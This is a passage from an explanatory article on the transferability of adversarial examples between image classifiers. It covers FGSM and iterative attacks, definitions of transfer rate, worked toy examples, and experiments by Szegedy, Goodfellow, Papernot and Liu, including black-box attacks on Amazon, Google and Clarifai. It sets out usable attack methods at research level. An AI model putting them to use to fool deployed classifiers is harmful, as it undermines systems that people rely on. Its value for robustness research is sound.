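# Why adversarial examples transfer between models, from the first observations to gradient alignment

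## What it means for an adversarial example to transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, an attacker takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and adds a pattern too faint for people to notice, and the classifier then gives the wrong label. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that neural networks have this weakness, and that an input made to fool one network often fools others, including networks with a different design or different training images. Researchers say that an adversarial example transfers when it fools a model other than the one it was made to fool.

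The attacker computes the altered input on one model, called the surrogate model (sometimes the source or substitute), and then tries it on a separate model, called the target model or victim. The two models may share no parameters, which makes transfer puzzling.

### A classifier, its loss and its input gradient

A classifier takes an input x, here a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each class. It predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss J(x, y), which is large when the model assigns low probability to the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, J(x, y) = −log p(y | x). After training the parameters stay fixed, so an attacker can treat the loss as a function of the input alone.

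Suppose a grey image has four pixels with brightnesses x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2), where 0 is black and 1 is white. A logistic regression classifies the image as A or B. It multiplies the pixels by the weights (2, −3, 1, −4) and adds the results to get a score, then predicts A if the score is positive. Here the score is 1.8 − 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.9. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts this to a probability of 0.71 for A. If A is the correct label, the loss is 0.34.

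As each of the four pixels brightens, the loss changes at the rates (−0.58, 0.87, −0.29, 1.16). Together these rates form the input gradient, which gives the direction in input space in which the loss rises fastest and how fast it rises in that direction. Darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the other two lowers the model's confidence in A. The predicted class changes to B where the score reaches zero. The surface on which a model's predicted class changes is called its decision boundary. The gradient points the same way at every input in this toy model, but in a deep network its direction varies with the input. The more slowly the gradient changes, the smoother the model.

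### The size of the change

The change to the input has to be limited, or an attacker could replace the picture with another one. This change is called a perturbation, and the largest size it may have is the budget, ε. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines a set of allowed perturbations around each input, chosen to approximate the changes that leave a picture looking the same to a person. Two common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). For example, the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.2.

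An ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change a little, while an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate most of the change on a few pixels. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) sets ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and ε = 5 for ℓ2 in its benchmark, and treats both as almost imperceptible. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 12, more than twice the ℓ2 budget.

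The fractions of 255 come from 8-bit images, whose brightness levels run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 is the same as 16 of those levels. What counts as small also depends on the data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used ε = 0.007 on a photograph but 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each MNIST pixel is essentially ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits.

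### How an attacker computes the perturbation

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's parameters and can therefore compute its gradients. Black-box attackers lack the parameters, but some send the target many queries and learn from its answers. A pure transfer attack doesn't use query feedback either. In the experiments in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker gets no parameters, gradients or query feedback from the target and has full access only to the surrogate.

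An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer. A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong answer, such as "airplane" for a picture of a dog. (The word refers to the chosen class and has nothing to do with the target model.)

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The attacker computes the input gradient ∇ₓJ once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input value by ε in the direction of its sign. For the four-pixel image with ε = 0.1, the signs are (−, +, −, +), so x′ = (0.8, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The score drops from 0.9 to −0.1 and the answer changes to B. Brightening all four pixels by 0.1 changes the image by the same amount but lowers the score only to 0.5, and the answer stays A.

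For logistic regression, FGSM finds the change that causes the largest increase in loss within the ℓ∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

For a deep network one gradient is only a local guide, because the gradient changes along the way. An iterative attack therefore takes many small steps. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wrote it as

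x′₀ = x,  x′ₙ₊₁ = Clip{x′ₙ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(x′ₙ, y))}

and it runs as follows.

1. Start from the clean input.
2. Compute the surrogate's input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip: pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the clean image, or that has left the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

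With a budget of 16 out of 255 and α = 1, their rule gives 20 rounds. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general name for this scheme, and attackers often start it from a random point inside the budget instead of the clean input. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen class and subtracts the gradient step, which lowers the loss for that class.

On the four-pixel model, the gradient's signs never change, so the iterative attack ends exactly where FGSM did. On deep networks, the two attacks give different results. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed both attacks on a ResNet-50 network, changing each pixel by at most 16/255. ResNet-50 misclassified 49.2% of the FGSM images and 99.6% of the iterative attack's images. VGG-16, a separate network, misclassified 54.6% of the FGSM images but only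 36.5% of the iterative attack's.

### Counting transfers

An attack can fail even on the surrogate, so *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls the attack's output a "candidate" adversarial image until the network misclassifies it. The target also misclassifies some clean images. Both facts complicate counting how many adversarial examples transfer.

Write f for the surrogate, g for the target and x′ for the altered input that an attack on f produces. For untargeted attacks, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, define the transfer rate as a conditional probability:

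P[ g(x′) ≠ y | f(x) = g(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y ]

Strictly defined, the transfer rate is the share of altered inputs misclassified by the surrogate that the target also misclassifies, counting only inputs that both models classify correctly when clean. For a targeted attack, the criterion for both models is assignment to the chosen class instead of misclassification. Many published figures use a looser definition.

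The difference is not small. Suppose that an attacker alters 100 inputs, all of which the surrogate classified correctly when clean. (The numbers are invented.)

| Target on the clean input | Surrogate on the altered input | Inputs | Target wrong on the altered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 60 | 24 |
| right | right (attack failed) | 20 | 2 |
| wrong | wrong | 15 | 14 |
| wrong | right (attack failed) | 5 | 5 |
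| All | | 100 | 45 |

With no filter, the rate is 45%. Wang, Ge and colleagues compute their attack success rate this way, which explains how FGSM could score higher on VGG-16 than on the surrogate, ResNet-50. At least 5.4% of the altered images fooled VGG-16 without fooling ResNet-50, so they did not transfer in the strict sense. Excluding the 20 inputs that the target already misclassified lowers the rate to 26 out of 80, or 32.5%. Excluding instead the 25 inputs on which the attack failed on the surrogate raises it to 38 out of 75, or 51%. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes this ratio as the most popular measure. With both filters, 24 of 60 inputs transfer, or 40%.

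A fifth candidate comes from *TRS* (2021), which counts an input as transferring if both models are right on the clean version and both are wrong on the altered one. By this definition, 24% of all 100 inputs transfer. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues object to such joint probabilities because they also depend on the two models' accuracy and on how well the attack works on the surrogate, which makes settings hard to compare. The objection seems right, because a stronger attack on f would raise the 24% even if the models had no more in common than before.

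Real measurements show the same distortion. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues attacked one copy of the Inception v3 network and tested the results on another copy, trained from different random starting weights and with its examples in a different order. Across all images, the second copy's error rate was 52% under FGSM and 51% under the iterative attack. Among only the images that the first copy classified correctly when clean and misclassified when altered, the rates were 56% and 46%. For an iterative attack aimed at the class that the first copy rated least likely, the same filter lowered the error rate from 32% to 13%. A network of this kind misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so the attack probably didn't cause most of the errors in that 32%.

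Even after filtering, a target may show a low transfer rate simply because every attack on it does badly. This can happen when developers harden the target by adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore also divide the success rate of the transferred attack by that of a white-box attack on the same target.

A transfer rate also describes a population of inputs and gives little information about any single one. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights and tested whether they agreed on which examples would transfer. Excluding examples that had fooled no target, agreement was 27% for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted ones.

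### Why the budget has to match

Suppose the four-pixel image is given to two target models, one with weights (1, −4, 2, −2) and the other with weights (3, 1, −1, −2) and a constant 1.3 subtracted from its total. Both give the clean image a score of 0.7 and classify it as A. The FGSM image computed on the surrogate at ε = 0.1 lowers the first target's score to −0.2 but the second's only to 0.4, so it transfers only to the first. Increasing the budget to ε = 0.25, with the same models, lowers the second target's score to −0.05, and the attack transfers to both.

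Real networks behave the same way. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of images that fooled the surrogate grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. A larger budget carries the input well past the surrogate's decision boundary, which can take it over the target's boundary too. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) calls this "overshoot". The budget can matter more than every other factor. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), a single attack on three commercial image-and-text models succeeded on average in 4.0% of cases at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. If the results for 8/255 and 16/255 appeared in separate papers, a reader might conclude that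 one attack was twice as good as the other.

The transfer rate is also harder to interpret at large perturbation budgets, because a strong enough perturbation damages the image so much that many models misclassify it even if they share no weakness. For this reason, Wang, Zheng and colleagues criticize untargeted tests at 16/255, a very common setting, and prefer 4/255. They also use targeted attacks at 16/255, because damage alone rarely produces one particular wrong label.

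There is no simple way to convert a rate at one perturbation budget into a rate at another, because the curves for different models can cross. In white-box tests for *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), one defended model was more accurate than another at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. It is safer to compare models over a range of budgets than at a single one.

### The angle between two gradients

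The two toy targets started from the same score, and yet one gave way at ε = 0.1 while the other held. What separates them is the direction of their input gradients. The standard measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(f, g) = ∇ₓJ_f · ∇ₓJ_g / (‖∇ₓJ_f‖ ‖∇ₓJ_g‖)

The dot in the numerator means multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding the products, and the bars in the denominator mean ℓ2 length. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The gradient alignment of two models is the value of this cosine at the same input. The surrogate's alignment is 0.88 with the first target and 0.47 with the second.

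If the attacker takes a small step of ℓ2 length ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss changes by approximately ε · ‖∇ₓJ_g‖ · cos(f, g). When the cosine between the two models' gradients is near zero, the step barely changes the target's loss, however much it raises the surrogate's.

Chance would also give a cosine near zero. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions, one for each value in a 224 × 224 colour image, typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude. If the gradients of two networks were unrelated, a small perturbation computed on one would hardly affect the other. Yet more than half of the FGSM images that fooled one copy of Inception v3 also fooled a separately trained copy.

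## The first observations, 2013 to 2016

An attacker who can't see inside a security program might train an imitation of it and attack the imitation instead. In one of the earliest transfer experiments, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, tried this on programs that classify PDF files as malicious or harmless. The programs used counts of about 100 keywords in each file. The attacker could only add keywords to a malicious file, because removing them can break it, and the attack was limited by the number added. Some targets were small neural networks, and others were support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them.

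The attacker knew the target's type and the features it used, but not its parameters or training data. The attacker labelled 100 other files with the target's predictions and trained a surrogate of the same type on them, whereas the target had been trained on 500 files. Even so, attacks computed on the surrogate evaded the target only slightly less often than attacks computed on the target itself.

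Training the surrogate on the target's answers made little difference. Biggio and colleagues got similar results with the files' true labels, because the target classified almost every file correctly. The surrogate was in effect a separate model trained on separate files from the same source.

Biggio and colleagues also worried that an altered file might fool the surrogate but not the target if it drifted into a region of input space with no training data, where nothing constrains either model's output. They added a term to the attack that pulls the altered file towards known harmless files. This helped against neural networks but made attacks on linear SVMs less successful. The gain on neural networks isn't good evidence that empty regions hinder transfer, because it also appeared when the attacker had full knowledge of the target and so needed no surrogate. Those networks' outputs were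 so flat far from the boundary that the plain attack often had no gradient to follow.

### The smallest perturbation that works

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made no attempt at imitation. They trained several image classifiers, searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each one, and then gave the altered images to the others. For an image x with m pixels and a chosen wrong class l, the search looks for the perturbation r that solves

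minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

where f is the network's predicted class. The second condition keeps every pixel within the valid range of brightness. For a neural network this problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimized a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for class l:

c·|r| + loss_f(x + r, l)

They searched for a value of the weight c that gave a solution the network classified as l. They ran each minimization with L-BFGS, an optimization method that estimates how the gradient is changing and so usually needs fewer steps than plain gradient descent.

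Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen label, whereas FGSM and PGD work within a preset limit on the perturbation's size. Their altered images therefore lie just across the surrogate's decision boundary, which greatly affects how well they transfer.

In "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013), Szegedy et al. found an adversarial example for every image and network they tried. AlexNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The researchers measured the size of each alteration as the root mean square (RMS) of the pixel changes, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The average for AlexNet was 0.0065.

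The transfer experiments used MNIST digits and six models. Three were linear classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two were networks with two hidden layers, named after their layer sizes (100-100-10 and 200-200-10). The sixth was a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The table gives the percentage of training images that each model misclassified. Each row is for a different way of altering the images. The number after "linear" is the strength of the weight decay.

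| Images computed on | RMS size | Linear 0.0001 | Linear 0.01 | Linear 1 | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear 0.01 | 0.1 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear 1 | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| 100-100-10 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 200-200-10 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
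| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| None (clean images) | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| None (random noise) | 0.3 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Some of these error rates show no transfer. The linear model with the strongest weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the images made for the 100-100-10 network, but also 21.2% of clean images. The 100-100-10 network made no errors on clean training images, so its 20.3% error on images made for the 200-200-10 network is due to transfer.

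The table also shows that transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Images computed on the linear model with weight decay 0.01 fooled the one with 0.0001 in 87.1% of cases. In the other direction the error was 11.7%, barely above the 10% on clean images. Much of this difference probably comes from the size of the perturbations. The search looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so a model that is harder to fool yields larger perturbations, which transfer better. The linear model with the strongest weight decay needed the largest perturbations, and its images fooled most of the other models more often than images from any other model did.

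But the direction of a perturbation matters as well as its size. The autoencoder's perturbations were larger than those of the 200-200-10 network, yet they fooled the 100-100-10 network less than half as often. Random noise more than twice as large as any perturbation in the table caused at most 5% error in the three nonlinear models.

### Networks trained on separate images

All six models had learned from the same images, so the shared errors might have come from quirks of that set. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained a 100-100-10 network and a 123-456-10 network on the first half, and another 100-100-10 network on the second. Each network misclassified about 2% of clean test images.

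This time they altered test images, which none of the networks had been trained on. They first tried the smallest perturbations, then scaled each one up to an RMS size of 0.1 without changing its direction.

| Computed on | Tried on | Error, smallest perturbation (about 0.06) | Error, stretched to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10, first half | 123-456-10, first half | 26.2% | 98% |
| 123-456-10, first half | 100-100-10, first half | 6.25% | 96% |
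| 100-100-10, first half | 100-100-10, second half | 5.9% | 43% |
| 100-100-10, second half | 100-100-10, first half | 8.2% | 27% |
| 123-456-10, first half | 100-100-10, second half | 5.1% | 22% |
| 100-100-10, second half | 123-456-10, first half | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | all three | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

Adversarial examples transferred much more often between networks trained on different images when the perturbations were enlarged. The first test used the smallest perturbations found to fool the first 100-100-10 network. These fooled a network with the same architecture, trained on the other half of the images, 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for noise. Making the same perturbations about two thirds larger raised the rate to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. A search for the smallest perturbation stops just past the point where the first network errs, so it is a very poor way to reveal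 what two networks have in common.

Sharing training images mattered more than sharing a design. At the larger size, nearly all the images made for one first-half network fooled the other, even though the two networks had different shapes. The two 100-100-10 networks had the same shape but were trained on different images, and transfer between them was 43% in one direction and 27% in the other. Since every perturbation now had the same size, size can't explain the remaining gap. But Szegedy and colleagues trained only one network of each kind, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is chance.

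### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as "pockets" in the space of images. The pockets are so improbable that random sampling around an image almost never hits one, yet they lie close to almost every image, just as rational numbers lie close to every real number. This would explain how a network can do very well on test images and still fail on images that look identical to them.

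The idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets does not explain transfer. If each network had its own pockets, an image in one network's pocket would rarely fall into another's. If the pockets were small, one would also expect stretching the perturbations to push some images out the far side, but every stretched example still fooled the network it was made for.

The paper also calculates an upper limit on a network's sensitivity. Each layer can magnify a change in its input by at most some factor, and the factors computed for AlexNet's eight layers multiply to about 790,000. A limit this loose allows for adversarial examples but doesn't prove that they exist. The calculation also covers only one network at a time, and Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that it did not attempt to explain why the examples transfer to other networks or training sets. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens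 and Szegedy proposed that the examples transfer because different models learn similar, nearly linear functions.

### Transfer between different kinds of model

Neural networks trained in similar ways might share a weakness that other classifiers lack. To test this, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five kinds of classifier on MNIST: a deep neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree (which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual pixels) and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which assigns the label of the most similar training image).

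They first measured transfer between models of the same kind, training five of each kind, each on a different set of 10,000 images. More than 94% of the altered images transferred between logistic regressions, and at least 49% transferred between deep networks. Rates were lower for the other three kinds. These rates look much higher than those of Szegedy and colleagues, but the perturbations were also much larger. The attack on the networks and logistic regressions was FGSM with ε = 0.3, which changes pixels by about five times the RMS size of the smallest perturbations in the earlier experiments.

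Transfer between different kinds of models was strong but very uneven. The SVM misclassified 91.4% of the images made for logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.4%. A majority vote of all five models got 44.1% of the same images wrong. The decision tree was the easiest target, with error rates from 47% to 89% depending on which model the images were made for. The deep network was the hardest, with rates from 0.8% to 38%.

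Papernot and colleagues matched the average perturbation size across most of the attacks but couldn't for the decision tree. Examples crafted on the tree changed the image only about a tenth as much as the others, so their low transfer rate is weak evidence that the models differ. The tree's high error as a target is harder to dismiss. Images computed from a logistic regression's gradient fooled it almost every time, even though a decision tree has no input gradient for that gradient to align with.

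### Surrogates trained on a remote service's answers

Most of these experiments gave the attacker a ready-made set of labelled images. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) studied an attacker who starts with only a handful of inputs. The attacker has the target label them and trains a poor first surrogate on those labels. The attacker then generates new inputs by moving the old ones in the directions in which the surrogate's output changes most, has the target label those too, and trains the surrogate again. The aim is mainly to match the target's decision boundaries, with high accuracy secondary.

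Their first target was a deep network that MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, had trained automatically and kept hidden. It classified 95% of clean digits correctly. One surrogate's training started from 150 MNIST test images and reached 81% accuracy. Another's started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad and reached 67%. At a perturbation size of ε = 0.3, the MetaMind network misclassified 84.2% of the images made to fool the first surrogate and 78.7% of those made to fool the second.

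So a mediocre classifier can be a good surrogate. In a test on German traffic signs, images made for a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, images made for two surrogates with 71% accuracy.

Both papers by Papernot's group report the same attack on models hosted by Amazon and Google. Each model classified about 92% of clean digits correctly. The table gives the share of altered images (ε = 0.3) that each model misclassified.

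| Surrogate | Labels requested | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.2% | 88.9% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.4% | 92.1% |
| Deep network | 800 | 87.4% | 84.5% |
| Deep network | 6,400 | 96.8% | 97.2% |

After 800 labels, the simpler surrogate did better on both services. The obvious reason in Amazon's case is that the hosted model was itself a logistic regression, as the researchers learned from the service's documentation. Google had not disclosed its method.

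*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, says that an attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data depends partly on luck, while one who copies the target's answers can work to improve the odds. The deep network's gains between 800 and 6,400 labels support this, although the traffic-sign result shows that a more accurate surrogate isn't always a better one.

In an appendix, Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the surrogate's and the target's input gradients over 10,000 test images. At pixels near the centre, where the digits are, the signs agreed more often than expected by chance, and agreement increased as the surrogate trained. Surrogates whose adversarial examples transferred less well also agreed with the target at fewer pixels. These results were an early hint that transfer is related to the direction of gradients, though they came from one small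 dataset.

The remote tests were only partly realistic because the researchers had created the hosted models themselves by uploading the MNIST training images. The surrogate's first training images therefore usually came from the same collection as the target's. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that the Google service was designed for customers' own data, whereas Google had trained its ready-made Cloud Vision service on large amounts of its own data. The tests showed that an attacker could succeed without knowing a model's design or parameters. They did not show whether the attack would work on large photographs, or against models trained on data that the attacker had never seen.

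### ImageNet, and attacks that aim at a chosen label

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They attacked five published networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. In the untargeted tests, their main iterative attack fooled the surrogate every time, so the figures for it are transfer rates in the strict sense.

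Larger perturbations again transferred more often. At most 16% of the images transferred from one network to another when the perturbations had an RMS size of 1.2 to 1.6 on the scale from 0 to 255, compared with 61% to 95% at a size of about 23. Random noise of the larger size caused errors on 14% to 33% of the photographs, so damage to the image explains only part of the effect. The larger perturbations exceed what a budget of 16/255 per pixel allows.

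Adversarial images did not clearly transfer better between networks of similar design. Images made for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often (83%) than images made for ResNet-152 (82%) or ResNet-101 (79%). Networks also tended to make the same mistake. In one test by Liu and colleagues, when an image made for VGG-16 fooled both networks of a pair, the two gave it the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, although 999 wrong labels were possible.

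Targeted attacks, by contrast, rarely transferred. Liu and colleagues gave each photograph a target label very different in meaning from the correct one. The surrogate assigned that label to all the images altered using it, but the other networks did so for at most 4%. Increasing the perturbation's RMS size to about 31 raised the best rate to only 5%. The networks apparently agree fairly well on which wrong labels are nearby, but not on how to reach a distant one.

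Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image which fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another. They therefore computed each perturbation on four of the five networks together, and kept the fifth as the target. For a chosen label y′ and k surrogates, the attack minimizes

−log[ (1/k) · Σᵢ pᵢ(y′ | x′) ]

where pᵢ(y′ | x′) is the probability that network i assigns to the chosen label. Minimizing this raises the average probability across the surrogates. It doesn't require every one of them to give way, and in fact not all of them did on every image.

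| Network left out | Gave the chosen label (targeted, RMS about 30) | Misclassified (untargeted, RMS about 17) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 98% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 95% |

The targeted perturbations were larger than in the first single-surrogate test, but single-surrogate attacks at about the same size had reached only 5%, so the extra networks must account for most of the improvement. The targeted attack worked best on the ResNets, perhaps because the four surrogates for each one included two other ResNets. The untargeted attack on several networks used smaller perturbations than the single-surrogate one and still did better. Liu and colleagues also found that the five networks' gradients were nearly at right angles to one another, although their decision boundaries lay close together.

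Finally, they tried their images on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service with its own set of labels. They submitted 100 original photographs, which it labelled sensibly, and 400 altered ones. They did not know Clarifai's model or training data, and they did not train a surrogate on its answers.

Most of the untargeted images fooled Clarifai. Among the targeted images, 57% of those made for VGG-16 alone and 76% of those made for four networks received labels unrelated to what the photograph showed. Only 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the four-network images received labels close to the target label. One photograph of rose hips was altered so that the surrogates would classify it as a stupa (a Buddhist shrine), and Clarifai labeled it "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

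The percentages are rough because the researchers judged by eye whether a label was close enough, and because the images made for four networks had larger perturbations than those made for VGG-16. But damage to the images probably doesn't explain the 18%.

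## The view that models learn similar linear weights

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear classifiers, and that adversarial examples transfer because different models learn similar weights. A year earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are so non-linear.

### How small changes add up

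Take a linear classifier with n inputs, weights w and score w·x. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η, the sum of the terms wᵢηᵢ. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, an attacker who wants to raise the score does best by giving every entry the size ε and the sign of its weight. Each term then equals ε|wᵢ|, and the score rises by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n

where m is the mean absolute weight. Flipping every sign lowers the score by the same amount. The budget ε does not depend on the number of inputs, but the shift grows with it. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier would ignore changes below that size. A linear classifier adds up thousands of them.

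Now suppose that a second model also has weights of size m, and that the two models' weights have the same sign on a fraction p of the inputs. The perturbation computed on the first model adds εm to the second model's score at the pn inputs where the signs agree, and subtracts εm at the other (1 − p)n. The second score therefore shifts by

εm·pn − εm·(1 − p)n = (2p − 1)·ε·m·n

which is (2p − 1) times the shift on the first.

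An MNIST digit has n = 784 pixels. With m = 0.02 and ε = 0.25, the first model's score shifts by 3.92. If the signs of the two models' weights agree on 70% of the pixels, the second model's score shifts by 1.57. In a logistic regression, a shift of 3.92 can change an answer the model gave a probability of up to 98%, and a shift of 1.57 can change one of up to 83%. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.25 typically shifts either score by only ε·m·√n, or 0.14, which can change only answers with a probability of up to about 53%. Two models whose weights agree only loosely can therefore still share most of their adversarial examples.

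With weights of equal size, 2p − 1 is also the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, here 0.4.

### From linear classifiers to networks

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately make deep networks nearly linear because this makes them easier to train. The usual building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Designers tune even the older S-shaped units to operate mostly in the straight middle part of the curve.

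They took FGSM's success as evidence, since the attack uses a single gradient, so it treats the network as linear. At ε = 0.25, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. They also tracked the network's score for each class as they varied ε along the FGSM direction for one digit, a 4. The scores formed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε.

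If the scores change roughly linearly, the adversarial examples for an image fill a broad region, rather than the scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues imagined. A perturbation then fools the target model if it points partly along the target's input gradient and is large enough. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw much more transfer when they scaled up their perturbations.

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained twelve maxout networks from different random seeds and combined their predictions. The combined classifier got 91.1% of digits wrong when they were altered to fool all twelve networks together, and 87.9% wrong when they were altered to fool only one. The other eleven networks could have outvoted the one under attack, so the altered digits must usually have fooled most of them too.

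### Agreement on the wrong class

Different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. To explain this, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training data.

A multiclass linear classifier has a weight vector wₖ for each class k, and a perturbation η changes the score of class k by wₖ·η. The classifier's new answer tends to be the class whose score rises most. If two models have similar weight vectors for every class, that will usually be the same class in both. The weights should also be similar when the models learn from different images, because a classifier that generalizes must learn much the same thing from any large enough sample. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* illustrates this with two logistic regressions that have similar-looking weights even though they were trained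 on different subsets of the MNIST 3s and 7s.

To check the idea, Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and tested them on two shallow models. One was softmax regression, which is logistic regression for more than two classes. The other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which assigns a class high probability only near a learned centre and is therefore far from linear.

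| Share given the maxout network's wrong class | Softmax regression | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Of all examples that fooled the maxout network | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Of examples that also fooled the second model | 84.6% | 54.3% |

The first row partly reflects how often each shallow model was wrong. Dividing it by the second row gives that frequency. About 65% of the examples that fooled the maxout network also fooled softmax regression, compared with 29% for the RBF network. So the examples transferred more often to the linear model and more often produced the same mistake there, as the hypothesis predicts.

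The RBF network's 54.3% is harder to interpret. It is well above the 11% expected from a random choice among the nine wrong classes. The RBF network also matched softmax regression's wrong class 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that its behaviour has a strong linear component. But the models might also agree because some classes look alike. A damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0, so any competent classifier might call it a 9. If similar classes explain the RBF network's agreement, only the gap between 54.3% and 84.6% supports shared linear weights, and that gap is a little uncertain because the two figures come from different sets of examples.

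Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that a significant share of the maxout network's errors fit their hypothesis. They conceded that it does not explain some errors, including some that transfer.

### Whether high dimension is to blame

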